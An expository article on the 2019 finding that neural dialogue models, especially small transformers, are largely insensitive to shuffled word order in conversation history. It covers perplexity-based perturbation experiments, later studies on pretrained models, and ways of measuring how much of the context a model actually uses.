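# Insensitivity of neural dialogue models to word order, and what it shows about their use of context

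## How a dialogue model reads a conversation

A neural dialogue model is a neural network trained on large collections of conversations between people to produce the next reply from what the speakers have said so far. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) examines how much of the conversation such models use, and opens with an example set in a clothes shop. A shop assistant offers help, and the customer asks for the Chinese-style clothing, adding, "I want to buy a silk coat". The assistant leads the way and remarks, "They're all handmade." The model has to supply the customer's next line and produces "How much is it?"

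The researchers then shuffled the words within each of the three turns (a turn is one speaker's contribution) but kept the turns in order. The offer of help became "I afternoon help you Good?! Can", and the customer's request now ended in "clothing want coat silk me Could to". The model again replied "How much is it?" A person could still tell from the shuffled text that somebody was shopping, but would probably ask what had gone wrong.

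The reply is sensible, and one can guess it from "buy", "coat" and "handmade" without knowing how those words fit together. A word or phrase that makes a reply guessable in this way is a lexical cue. This one conversation does not establish that the model relied on such cues. Sankar and colleagues found similar insensitivity in several models and datasets, most strikingly in transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. The conclusions we can draw from this depend on how these models turn a conversation into a reply.

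### Predicting a reply one token at a time

A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words; in English most tokens correspond roughly to words. A dialogue model is a language model with a condition attached: it predicts the reply given the dialogue history, meaning everything that the speakers said before that reply. If the history $x$ consists of the turns $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the reply $y$ of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, then

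$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P_\theta(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. For the reply in the shop, the model multiplies the probability of "How" given the history by the probability of "much" given the history and "How", and so on up to the question mark. To generate a reply, it picks a token, appends it, and repeats the calculation for the next one.

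Every factor of this product is conditioned on the conversation history, but also on the words already in the reply. After "How much is", for example, the word "it" is a good guess whatever the customer wants.

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a neural network on chats from an IT helpdesk and on film subtitles. They joined up the conversation so far, fed it to the network, and adjusted the parameters to make the true reply more probable. They noted that people talk to exchange information over a longer stretch, and that predicting the next line does not capture this aim. The training objective also does not specify how the model should predict the reply, so if lexical cues are enough to make the true reply probable, training will reward the model for using them.

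The usual measure of success is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token of the true text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)\right)$$

Lower is better. A model that gave every token of the true reply a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens at each step. Vinyals and Le's network reached 8 on the helpdesk chats, against 18 for an n-gram model, which predicts from the last few words only. On the film subtitles the figures were 17 and 28. (The helpdesk figures and the subtitle figures are not comparable with each other, because the vocabularies differed: 20,000 words in one case and 100,000 in the other.)

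Sankar and colleagues used perplexity to detect the effect of a perturbation, a deliberate change to the dialogue history. They computed the perplexity of the true reply, which a person gave in the original conversation, with the intact history and again with the perturbed one. The perplexity increase is the second value minus the first. The silk-coat example instead compares two replies that the model generated.

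### From recurrent networks to transformers

The oldest relevant design is the recurrent encoder-decoder. One network, the encoder, reads the history token by token and maintains a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as a running summary. At each step it computes the new state from the current token and the previous state, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. A second network, the decoder, starts from the final state and produces the output. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) built both parts from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks designed to help information survive over many steps, and trained them to translate English into French. Word order affects an LSTM's calculation without any added mechanism, because a word at the start of a sentence is combined with a different previous state than the same word at the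 end. When Sutskever and colleagues plotted the final states for a set of short phrases, the phrases grouped by meaning, even where the meaning depended mainly on word order. They also found that reversing every source sentence raised BLEU, a score of overlap with human translations, from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal brings the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation. It also preserves the order information, since one fixed rule recovers every original sentence and no such rule can undo a random shuffle, so the higher score is not evidence that order is unimportant.

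Attention came next, as a cure for a bottleneck. The encoder had to squeeze a sentence of any length into one vector of fixed size. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a state $h_j$ for every input position instead, and had the decoder compute a fresh mixture of them for each output word:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

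The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one, and each depends on how well the state $h_j$ matches the decoder's current state. Attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Vinyals and Le tried it on film subtitles and saw no significant gain in perplexity, so attention may be less useful for dialogue. Because the order of terms does not affect a sum, attention adds no information about order, and that information must already be in the recurrent encoder's states. The model in the silk-coat example was an LSTM with attention.

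Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence altogether. In their transformer each token's vector gives rise to a query, a key and a value. The network compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens, converts the matches into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

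Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. Any token can draw on any other in a single step. However, the computation ignores order, so rearranging the input changes the position of each token's vector but not the vector itself. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) calls this property permutation-equivariance, and *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) describes a transformer without position information as "entirely invariant to sequence ordering".

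Attention alone does not register word order, so transformers use position embeddings, vectors that depend only on a token's position. The model adds one to each token's own vector before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues calculated theirs from sine and cosine waves of different lengths, and vectors learned in training worked almost equally well. The later layers therefore have access to word order, but training determines how much they use it. An LSTM could also learn to do little more than add up its words, but it would have to learn to discard order, whereas a transformer has to learn to use it.

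Most current language models have no separate encoder. GPT, Claude and Llama, as Jurafsky and Martin note, are all decoders: one network that predicts each token from the tokens before it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, brought this design to dialogue with 147 million exchanges from the website Reddit. They joined all the turns of a conversation, reply included, into one long text $x_1, \dots, x_N$. If the history takes up the first $k$ tokens, the probability of the reply is

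$$\prod_{n=k+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

which is the earlier formula in another notation. Chat assistants work on the same principle. A chat template, such as the one in the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), converts the contributions of user and assistant into a single token sequence with markers for speakers and boundaries.

Zhang and colleagues' model differs from the encoder-decoder in two ways that are relevant to word order. First, every turn after the opening one in its training data was also a target, so the weights that process the history had to learn to predict it word by word. The next word in a sentence depends heavily on the order of the words before it. Second, a token in a decoder can draw only on earlier tokens. With two or more layers, this restriction gives the model some information about word order even without position embeddings.

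### Bags of words and compositional structure

"Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" contain the same three words. A bag of words, which records only which words occur and how often, is therefore the same for both. If a model represents each word as a vector, adding the vectors also gives the same result for both sentences, as does multiplying them component by component. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024), in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, use addition as a baseline to show how far a model can get without composition.

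The two sentences differ in their compositional structure, the arrangement that determines who did what to whom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* calls a system of symbols compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its syntactic structure and the meanings of its simple parts. This is why, as Fodor and colleagues observe, a person can understand "man bites dog" without having heard of such an incident, and why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". English conveys much of this structure through word order, so *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) treats sensitivity to order as part of knowing a sentence's syntax. It quotes the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 remark that "language is not merely a bag of words".

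However, the same reply can fit sentences with different meanings. "Was anybody hurt?" works whether a man bit a dog or a dog bit a man, though "Did the dog need stitches?" works only if the man bit the dog. A dialogue model that worked from a bag of words, ignoring their order, would do well as long as conversations mostly called for replies that fit either meaning.

### The inference from insensitivity to non-use

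Sankar and colleagues trained their models on intact conversations and perturbed the history only at test time. Their central premise was that a model makes little use of a kind of information if destroying that information hardly affects it. For the word shuffle, one can set the argument out like this:

1. A word shuffle destroys the information in the order of the words, and preserves which words occur in which turn.
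2. If the model's prediction of the reply depended on the order of the words, destroying that information would change the prediction.
3. The prediction does not change.
4. So the model was not using the order of the words.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But if the prediction did change, that would not prove that the model had analysed the sentences, since scrambled text looks unlike anything in its training data and might disrupt the calculation for that reason alone.

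Premise 3 rests on the measured increase in perplexity. The model predicts a distribution over all possible replies, but the perplexity increase is a single number about one reply, averaged over tokens that hardly depend on the history, such as the "it" in "How much is it?". Shuffling might therefore change much about the prediction that this average doesn't capture.

The word order may also have carried no information that the reply required. Vinyals and Le asked their model "are you a leader or a follower?" and then "are you a follower or a leader?" It answered "i'm a leader" both times, which was correct because the two questions mean the same thing. (The model was not always this consistent. It said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" but a doctor when asked "what do you do?") Similarly, the words "customer", "buy" and "coat" show who is buying what in any order, because a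 coat cannot buy anything. If the words alone determine the reply, shuffling them would affect a model with a perfect command of grammar no more than a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

Finally, the model may be able to recover the original order from the shuffled words. Most English speakers could rebuild "I want to buy a silk coat" from its scattered words, and a network trained on enough text might do something similar, either explicitly or in its hidden states. The unchanged reply would then come from knowledge of sentence structure, which the test was supposed to show the model lacked.

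## The 2019 experiment that found the insensitivity

The dialogue about the silk coat comes from a six-page paper that Sankar and colleagues published at ACL 2019, a computational linguistics conference. Dialogue models of the time often produced dull replies such as "Thank you" or drifted off topic. Researchers often attributed this to how the models used the dialogue history, but few had tested the idea. Sankar and colleagues trained three kinds of model on four collections of conversations and then damaged the histories in ten ways.

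The 0.15 increase in perplexity from shuffling words is hard to interpret without the results of some of the other nine tests. Deleting every noun, for example, raised the same model's perplexity by 2.60.

### Datasets, models and perturbations

Two of the datasets consist of casual conversation. DailyDialog, the source of the silk-coat dialogue, has 13,000 dialogues about everyday matters, averaging 7.9 turns. Persona Chat has 10,900 dialogues, averaging 14.8 turns, between crowdworkers who each played a randomly assigned character. In the other two datasets, the speakers have a task. MutualFriends has 11,000 dialogues, averaging 11.4 turns, in which two speakers compare what they know about their friends to try to find the one they have in common. The bAbI dialogues are synthetic conversations about booking a restaurant. Sankar and colleagues used the hardest of the five bAbI tasks, which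 combines the other four and has 1,000 dialogues, averaging 13 user turns.

All three models were encoder-decoders. Two were LSTMs with two layers and hidden states of 128 numbers, one without attention (the plain LSTM) and one with it (the attention LSTM). The third was a transformer with two layers, two attention heads (attention calculations that run side by side) and vectors of 300 numbers, which made it much smaller than the transformers then common in machine translation. Sankar and colleagues had tried one that resembled Vaswani and colleagues' original, but it overfitted on all four datasets, meaning it learned the training conversations too closely to predict new ones well.

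The researchers trained every model in ParlAI, an open-source framework for dialogue research, with its default settings. They perturbed the context only at test time, as Khandelwal and colleagues had done with LSTM language models a year earlier. Each result is an average over five runs.

Five of the perturbations acted on whole turns: shuffling the turns, reversing their order, deleting the first turn, deleting the last turn, and deleting all but the last turn. The other five acted on the words inside every turn: shuffling them, reversing them, deleting a random 30% of them, deleting all nouns, and deleting all verbs. The researchers applied each perturbation separately.

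The table lists Sankar and colleagues' results for five of the ten. The "Intact" column shows the perplexity with the undamaged history, and the columns to its right show the increase in perplexity.

| Dataset | Model | Intact | Word shuffle | Word reversal | Nouns deleted | Turn shuffle | Last turn only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Plain LSTM | 32.90 | 3.37 | 3.10 | 1.06 | 3.35 | 1.70 |
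| | Attention LSTM | 29.65 | 2.82 | 3.29 | 2.22 | 2.54 | 4.76 |
| | Transformer | 28.73 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 2.60 | 0.82 | 3.28 |
| Persona Chat | Plain LSTM | 43.24 | 1.29 | 1.95 | 0.75 | 6.29 | 3.27 |
| | Attention LSTM | 42.90 | 2.03 | 2.39 | 1.20 | 6.70 | 4.44 |
| | Transformer | 40.78 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 1.90 |
| MutualFriends | Plain LSTM | 14.17 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| | Attention LSTM | 10.60 | 2.35 | 4.59 | 3.28 | 1.24 | 32.13 |
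| | Transformer | 10.63 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 20.11 |
| bAbI, task 5 | Plain LSTM | 1.28 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 43.61 | 1.31 |
| | Attention LSTM | 1.06 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 41.21 | 9.14 |
| | Transformer | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 4.06 |

### The transformer used the words but hardly their order

On DailyDialog, the word shuffle raised the transformer's perplexity from 28.73 to 28.88, or by about half a percent. If the model had simply ignored the history, every other perturbation would have had an equally small effect. But deleting the nouns cost 2.60, about 17 times as much as shuffling. Deleting a random 30% of the words cost 1.20, and deleting everything except the last turn cost 3.28. So the transformer did use the earlier turns, and it used the nouns in them, but it made hardly any use of the order of the words. (The larger figures varied a good deal between runs,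 with standard deviations of 0.98 for the nouns and 1.37 for the last turn alone, but the gap is wide enough to survive that.)

Ungrammatical input alone is unlikely to explain why deleting nouns from the history confused the model, because a random shuffle makes a text at least as ungrammatical and did almost no harm. The change in the remaining words' positions is also an unlikely explanation, because shuffling moves words too.

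Sankar and colleagues concluded that transformers "could be learning bag-of-words like representations". The qualifier "like" matters because a model that reduced the whole history to a single bag of words would not react to a turn shuffle, which raised this transformer's perplexity by 0.82 on DailyDialog and by 1.22 on Persona Chat. A word shuffle moves a word within its turn, whereas a turn shuffle can move it from the start of the conversation to the end. The transformer seems to have been sensitive to roughly where in the conversation a word occurred, but to have made little use of its place in the sentence.

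Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) found related evidence in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*. They trained small models of the same three kinds on DailyDialog, also in ParlAI, then trained classifiers on the models' internal vectors for eight tasks, such as recognising what a user wants or what kind of answer a question calls for. The classifiers reached an average accuracy of 60.7% with the output of the transformer's encoder, and 74.7% with plain averages of the transformer's word vectors, one for the latest turn and one for all the earlier turns. The averages did better even though they contain no information about word order within a turn, which the encoder had access to. However, these tasks are not the same as producing a reply, and Saleh and colleagues noted that an encoder might discard information the tasks require because it does not help with dialogue.

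The transformer's insensitivity to word order held on all four datasets. On each of them, the three perturbations that affected it least were shuffling the words, reversing the words and deleting the first turn, and none of these raised its perplexity by more than 0.27. The contrast with other perturbations was as clear on MutualFriends and bAbI as on DailyDialog. When only the last turn was kept, the transformer's perplexity nearly tripled on MutualFriends and rose almost fivefold on bAbI. The evidence from Persona Chat is weaker because the transformer used little of the history there in any form. Deleting the nouns raised its perplexity by only 0.32, and deleting everything except the last turn raised it by less than 5%, so the change of 0.01 from shuffling the words is not much evidence about order in particular.

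### The recurrent models depended on order much more

In their introduction, Sankar and colleagues describe both recurrent models and transformers as "particularly insensitive" to shuffling or reversing the words within every turn. Their results support this for transformers, but only partly for recurrent models. On DailyDialog, shuffling the words raised the plain LSTM's perplexity by 3.37, about 10%, which is 22 times the transformer's increase. Of the other nine perturbations, only deleting the last turn (5.08) and reversing the order of the turns (4.04) raised the plain LSTM's perplexity more. Deleting every noun raised it less than a third as much as shuffling did.

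Shuffling the words raised the attention LSTM's perplexity by about 10% on DailyDialog, 22% on MutualFriends and 24% on bAbI. The bAbI increase was only 0.25, but the model started at 1.06, and the lowest possible perplexity is 1. In proportion, this was the largest effect of word shuffling on any model in the experiment. The description "particularly insensitive" fits the recurrent models best on Persona Chat, where shuffling raised their perplexity by 3% and 5%, and it also fits the plain LSTM on MutualFriends, where the increase was 2%.

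The reply in the silk-coat example came from the attention LSTM, whose predictions did depend on word order on average. The example is consistent with this, because a reply can become less probable and still be the one the model produces.

The word reversals suggest that the recurrent models' sensitivity to word order did not come from a better understanding of sentences. Reversal, unlike shuffling, preserves the information in a turn, so it should have done no harm if the models had suffered only from a loss of information. But it did more harm than shuffling in seven of the eight combinations of recurrent model and dataset, all except the plain LSTM on DailyDialog. The models had been trained only on sentences in their normal order, and they performed worse when the order was unfamiliar. Some of the damage from shuffling presumably had the same cause, though the experiment does not show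 how much.

The recurrent models relied more on word order than the transformer did, but they were no better at predicting the true reply. On intact histories, the transformer had the lowest perplexity on DailyDialog and Persona Chat, and it practically tied with the attention LSTM on the other two datasets. Either word order contributed little to predicting these replies, or models of this size could not learn to benefit from it.

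Shuffling the turns in bAbI produced the experiment's most dramatic results. It raised the plain LSTM's perplexity by 43.61, from 1.28 to about 45, and the transformer's by only 0.38. Sankar and colleagues took the recurrent models' greater sensitivity to turn order as a sign that they might be better at modelling how a conversation develops. However, deleting everything except the last turn raised the plain LSTM's perplexity by only 1.31. A shuffled history still contains that turn, though it no longer shows that the turn came last, so missing content can't explain most of the 43.61 increase. The LSTM probably treated whichever turn was now at the end as the one to answer, and predicted a reply to it with great confidence. That would make it sensitive to turn order, but only through a fairly crude form of conversation modelling.

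Testing ten perturbations on four datasets gives 40 comparisons. The attention LSTM was the most sensitive model in 24 of them, the plain LSTM in nine and the transformer in six, with one tie. Four of the transformer's six came from deleting nouns or verbs, one from deleting the first turn, and one from reversing the order of turns in MutualFriends, so none involved the order of words.

Sankar and colleagues also concluded that attention helps a model use the earlier parts of a conversation, because performance dropped more for models with attention than for those without it when only the last turn remained. This was true of the attention LSTM on all four datasets and of the transformer on three. On Persona Chat, the transformer's performance dropped less (1.90) than the plain LSTM's (3.27).

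### Limits of the experiment

The models were small and were trained from scratch on at most 13,000 dialogues. This may be too little data to learn what word order contributes, particularly for a transformer, which has no built-in tendency to process words in sequence. Sankar and colleagues acknowledged that their models might not be the best available, but argued that they were still competitive and that many researchers used them as baselines. They tested one size of transformer in one framework with its default settings, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a larger transformer, or the same one with different settings, would have been equally insensitive.

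All the figures are also perplexities of the true reply. Apart from the silk-coat example, the paper contains no replies that the models generated, and nobody judged whether the replies to damaged histories were still sensible. Lan and Wei (2020), in *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog*, considered perplexity unsuitable for dialogue and repeated all ten perturbations with two automatic scores for generated replies. BERTScore measures how close a reply's meaning is to that of the true one, and BERT-RUBER is a trained score that tracks human judgements more closely than most. For a small recurrent network with added self-attention, the perturbations lowered BERT-RUBER by an average of 7.46% on DailyDialog and 17.34% on a dataset of questions about videos. Damaging the history therefore did make the replies worse, but Lan and Wei reported only averages over all ten perturbations.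 Deleting the last turn may account for much of the decline and shuffling words for very little.

The same problem affects a later study that also used perplexity as its score. *Learning from Perturbations* (Zhou, Li and Li, 2021) reports that perplexity rose by 2.71 for a small transformer on DailyDialog, compared with 0.15 in the 2019 experiment. But the 2.71 combines the effects of many perturbations, some of which replaced whole turns or individual words with random ones.

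### Repeating the word shuffle on pretrained models

*Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models* (He, Liu and Cho, 2019) is the closest thing to a direct repetition of the experiment on larger models. It used a transformer with six encoder layers, six decoder layers, 16 attention heads and vectors of 1,024 numbers. Before training the model on dialogue, He, Liu and Cho pretrained it on 100 million sentences from news articles, which contain about 2.7 billion words, compared with 1.3 million in DailyDialog.

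They compared two kinds of pretraining. In next-sentence pretraining, the model reads several sentences of an article and produces the one that follows, which is much like producing a reply. In masked pretraining, it reads a single sentence with a gap and fills the gap. They then fine-tuned the pretrained models by continuing the training on dialogue, and also trained the same network on dialogue from scratch. Besides DailyDialog, they used Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, and the Cornell Movie corpus of film scripts. The table lists the percentage by which shuffling the words of the history raised perplexity.

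| Training | DailyDialog | Switchboard | Cornell Movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Masked pretraining, then dialogue | 24% | 15% | 21% |
| Next-sentence pretraining, then dialogue | 41% | 17% | 31% |

Pretraining made the same network much more sensitive to shuffling on all three datasets, so not all transformers share the near-total insensitivity of the 2019 transformers.

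The pretrained models also still predicted better when the history was shuffled. On Cornell Movie, the model with next-sentence pretraining had a perplexity of 28.06 with intact histories and 36.88 with shuffled ones, while the model without pretraining had 49.48 with intact ones. The pretrained model did use word order, but with shuffled words and what it had learned from the news, it still predicted better than the other model did with intact sentences.

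On news articles, before any fine-tuning, shuffling more than doubled the pretrained model's perplexity, from 17.33 to 36.56. This suggested to He and colleagues that fine-tuning on dialogue makes a model lose some of its ability to use context. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because word order may matter more for continuing a news article than for answering a remark. They had better evidence from a variant in which they mixed news articles into the fine-tuning data to help the model keep its earlier skills. On the same DailyDialog conversations, the effect of shuffling rose from 41% to 60%. On the other two datasets it rose only slightly, from 17% to 19% and from 31% to 34%.

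One figure in the table is hard to reconcile with Sankar and colleagues' results. On DailyDialog, He and colleagues' transformer lost 12% even without pretraining, compared with half a percent for the transformer in the original experiment. He and colleagues used a much larger network, which may explain some of the gap. They may also have used a harsher shuffle. They describe shuffling "the words in the context input", and if that means the whole history at once, words could move from one turn to another. Such a shuffle would also destroy the information about who said what and which words came last. It is therefore risky to compare their percentages with those of 2019, but their own models can still be compared with each other because they were all tested the same way.

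There seems to be no published word-shuffle test of DialoGPT, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Reddit, or of BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook released in 2020. Lan and Wei left DialoGPT out of their comparison because they considered it essentially the same as the small self-attention model they tested. The results of He and colleagues are a good reason to doubt this, since pretraining alone made a large difference to a network whose design stayed the same. The test would not be difficult to run, because ParlAI's *Mutators* documentation page lists word shuffling as a ready-made option that works with any of the framework's datasets.

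No published experiment appears to have shuffled the words within turns for the chat models of 2025 and 2026 either. The nearest studies alter or remove whole turns. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), for example, chat models often did about as well on real conversations with a reduced history as with the full one.

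## Measuring how much a model's behaviour changes

An increase in perplexity means little without the value it started from. When Sankar and colleagues shuffled the words of DailyDialog conversations, the transformer's perplexity rose by 0.15 and the plain LSTM's by 3.37. When they shuffled the turns of bAbI conversations, the transformer's perplexity rose by 0.38. Relative to the starting perplexity, that increase was about three times as large as the LSTM's increase on DailyDialog.

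### Perplexity increases on a common scale

Perplexity is an exponential, and taking logarithms undoes this. If $x$ is the intact history, $x'$ the perturbed one and $y_{<i}$ the part of the true reply before token $i$, then

$$\ln\frac{\text{perplexity with } x'}{\text{perplexity with } x} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\log P_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - \log P_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x')\right]$$

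The left side needs only the two perplexities. The right side is the average log-probability that each token of the true reply loses, in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A loss of 0.1 nats per token makes each token about 10% less probable on average. The table converts some of Sankar and colleagues' results. (They averaged the perplexities over five runs. Converting each run first would be slightly more exact.)

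| Model and dataset | Perturbation | Perplexity | Increase | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, DailyDialog | Word shuffle | 28.73 to 28.88 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| Transformer, DailyDialog | Turn shuffle | 28.73 to 29.55 | 0.82 | 0.028 |
| Plain LSTM, DailyDialog | Word shuffle | 32.90 to 36.27 | 3.37 | 0.098 |
| Plain LSTM, Persona Chat | Turn reversal | 43.24 to 56.35 | 13.11 | 0.265 |
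| Transformer, bAbI | Turn shuffle | 1.07 to 1.45 | 0.38 | 0.304 |

On this scale, an increase of 0.38 on bAbI is a bigger effect than one of 13.11 on Persona Chat. For a ten-token reply, a change of 0.304 nats per token cuts the probability of the whole reply to about a twentieth of its original value. On DailyDialog, the transformer's 0.005 would cut it by only 5%, and the LSTM's 0.098 by 62%. The LSTM's change on DailyDialog is still 19 times the transformer's after the conversion, compared with 22 times before.

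Converting perplexity changes to nats also matters when the reported change is zero. Shuffling words raised the transformer's perplexity on bAbI by 0.00 after rounding, but from a starting value of 1.07, the actual increase could be almost 0.005 nats. That is nearly as large as the effect on DailyDialog, so the zero does not show that the model was less sensitive on bAbI.

### The intact words of the true reply

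The average also includes tokens such as the "it" in "How much is it?", which a model can predict from the earlier words of the true reply because those words stay in order. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) raises the same concern about translation, where a model given the surrounding sentences might instead rely on the words it has already translated.

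Averaging over tokens dilutes the effect of the history. An average drop in log-probability of 0.005 nats could mean that every token became half a percent less probable, or that one token in about 130 became half as probable and the others did not change. Gains on some tokens can also cancel losses on others.

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this dilution in long documents. In one task, models had to find a number in a long text. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on the text. Perplexity on the number tracked the models' accuracy closely, while perplexity on the other tokens was almost unrelated to it. In ordinary text nobody has marked the tokens that matter, so Fang and colleagues compared each token's log-probability given the full context with its log-probability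 given only a short stretch before it. In a collection of government reports, the full context raised the log-probability by more than 2 nats for fewer than 10% of tokens. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used the same collection but lengthened the short stretch to 4,096 tokens and also required that the model predict the token well with the full context, and only 1.42% of tokens qualified.

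Most of the remaining tokens depend at least slightly on the distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. The benefit seems to consist of many slight gains and a few large ones, and an average doesn't separate the two.

Distance from the shuffled text further dilutes the effect. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) found that shuffling the first 256 tokens of a text had very little effect on how well the model predicted tokens more than 50 places after the shuffled part. A shuffled history would therefore barely affect many of the tokens in a long reply.

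Fang and colleagues' remedy could be applied to dialogue by averaging the per-token loss over only the tokens that an intact history makes much easier to predict. On long documents, perplexity restricted to such tokens had a correlation of -0.96 with scores on a set of long-context tasks, while ordinary perplexity had almost none.

### The share of the history's benefit that shuffling destroys

A model that gains little from the history has little to lose when somebody shuffles it. One can correct for this by dividing the loss from shuffling by the loss from removing the history altogether:

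$$\text{share lost} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average negative log-probability per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A share of 0% means that shuffling did not worsen the model's predictions, and 100% means that the model predicted no better with the shuffled history than with no history. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, define a ratio of this form for long texts. However, they train a new model for each kind of damage, so they measure usable information, meaning what a model can learn to extract from the damaged text.

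The denominator is itself a measure of context use, but *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) warns against comparing it between models with different numbers of parameters. The ratio partly avoids this problem because it compares each model's loss with that model's own benefit.

Sankar and colleagues did not test an empty history, so the closest substitute is their test that kept only the last turn. That raised the DailyDialog transformer's loss by 0.108 nats per token, while shuffling raised it by 0.0052, or about 5% as much. For the plain LSTM, keeping only the last turn raised the loss by 0.050 and shuffling raised it by 0.098, or about 190% as much. The table gives this percentage for every model and dataset.

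| Dataset | Plain LSTM | Attention LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 194% | 61% | 5% |
| Persona Chat | 40% | 47% | 0.5% |
| MutualFriends | 22% | 14% | 0.6% |
| bAbI, task 5 | 10% | 9% | 0% |

The ratio changes the interpretation of two results. Word shuffling raised the attention LSTM's perplexity on bAbI by a larger percentage than it did for any other model on any dataset, but that increase was only 9% of the benefit the LSTM got from the earlier turns. On Persona Chat, the transformer used so little of the history that we would expect shuffling to have a small effect, but the effect was close to zero even relative to the small benefit the history provided.

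The baseline is imperfect because keeping only the last turn leaves that turn intact, whereas the word shuffle scrambles it along with the earlier turns. A share can therefore exceed 100% even if shuffled words are better than no words. The plain LSTM's share was 194%, which means it predicted better from one intact turn than from a whole scrambled conversation. Some of the damage may arise because scrambled text is unfamiliar to the model. For the transformer, the baseline probably makes the share too high, since removing the last turn too would presumably hurt prediction more and enlarge the denominator.

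The ratio is also noisy, because both of its parts vary across runs. The transformer's increase was 3.28 with only the last turn (standard deviation 1.37) and 0.15 with shuffling (standard deviation 0.08). Moving each figure by up to one standard deviation gives shares from about 2% to 12%.

An empty history would be a better baseline, but a model may perform badly on one simply because it was never trained on any. In one experiment, O'Connor and Andreas dealt with this by randomly replacing part of the context during training with padding tokens, which carry no content. A dialogue model trained the same way would give a fair value for $L_{\text{removed}}$.

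### Comparing the generated replies

All the scores so far are for the reply a person gave. To find out whether the model's own reply would change, one has to generate a reply to each version of the history, as in the silk-coat example.

The simplest score is the identical-reply rate, the percentage of conversations in which the two replies match word for word. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, a reply stays the same as long as each of its tokens remains the most probable, even if its probability falls a lot. But if two tokens are almost tied for first word, a tiny change can switch them and produce a very different reply. A model that answers "Thank you" to nearly everything would also get a high rate, so it helps to check how often the model gives the same reply to two unrelated conversations.

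BLEU gives partial credit for shared words and phrases. *Less is More* (Feng, Qu and Haffari, 2023) used a model's reply to the intact history as the reference and scored its reply to a history with missing turns against it. A low score means that the wording changed a lot, but the meaning may be the same, since "How much is it?" and "What's the price?" have no words in common. Adding "not" to a long sentence can reverse its meaning and hardly lower its score. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) found that BLEU had very little correlation, if any, with people's ratings of replies, but it compared each reply with a human one, and many good replies look nothing like the human one. That objection is weaker here, because BLEU is only used to measure how much the wording changed between two replies from the same model.

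Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. An older version represents a sentence of $n$ words by the average of its word vectors,

$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v(w_j)$$

and compares two sentences by the cosine of the angle between their averages. Like any sum of word vectors, this average ignores word order, so a sentence and any shuffled version of it have a similarity of exactly 1.

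Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, used this similarity measure on technical-support conversations with neighbouring words swapped. The original and altered histories had a similarity of 1.00 for both of their models. They treated such figures as a sign of how much change a model perceives, but this reading does not work for word order, because the calculation gives 1.00 whatever the model does. The replies to the original and altered histories had an average similarity of 0.71 for one model and 0.86 for the other, so both models had reacted to the swaps.

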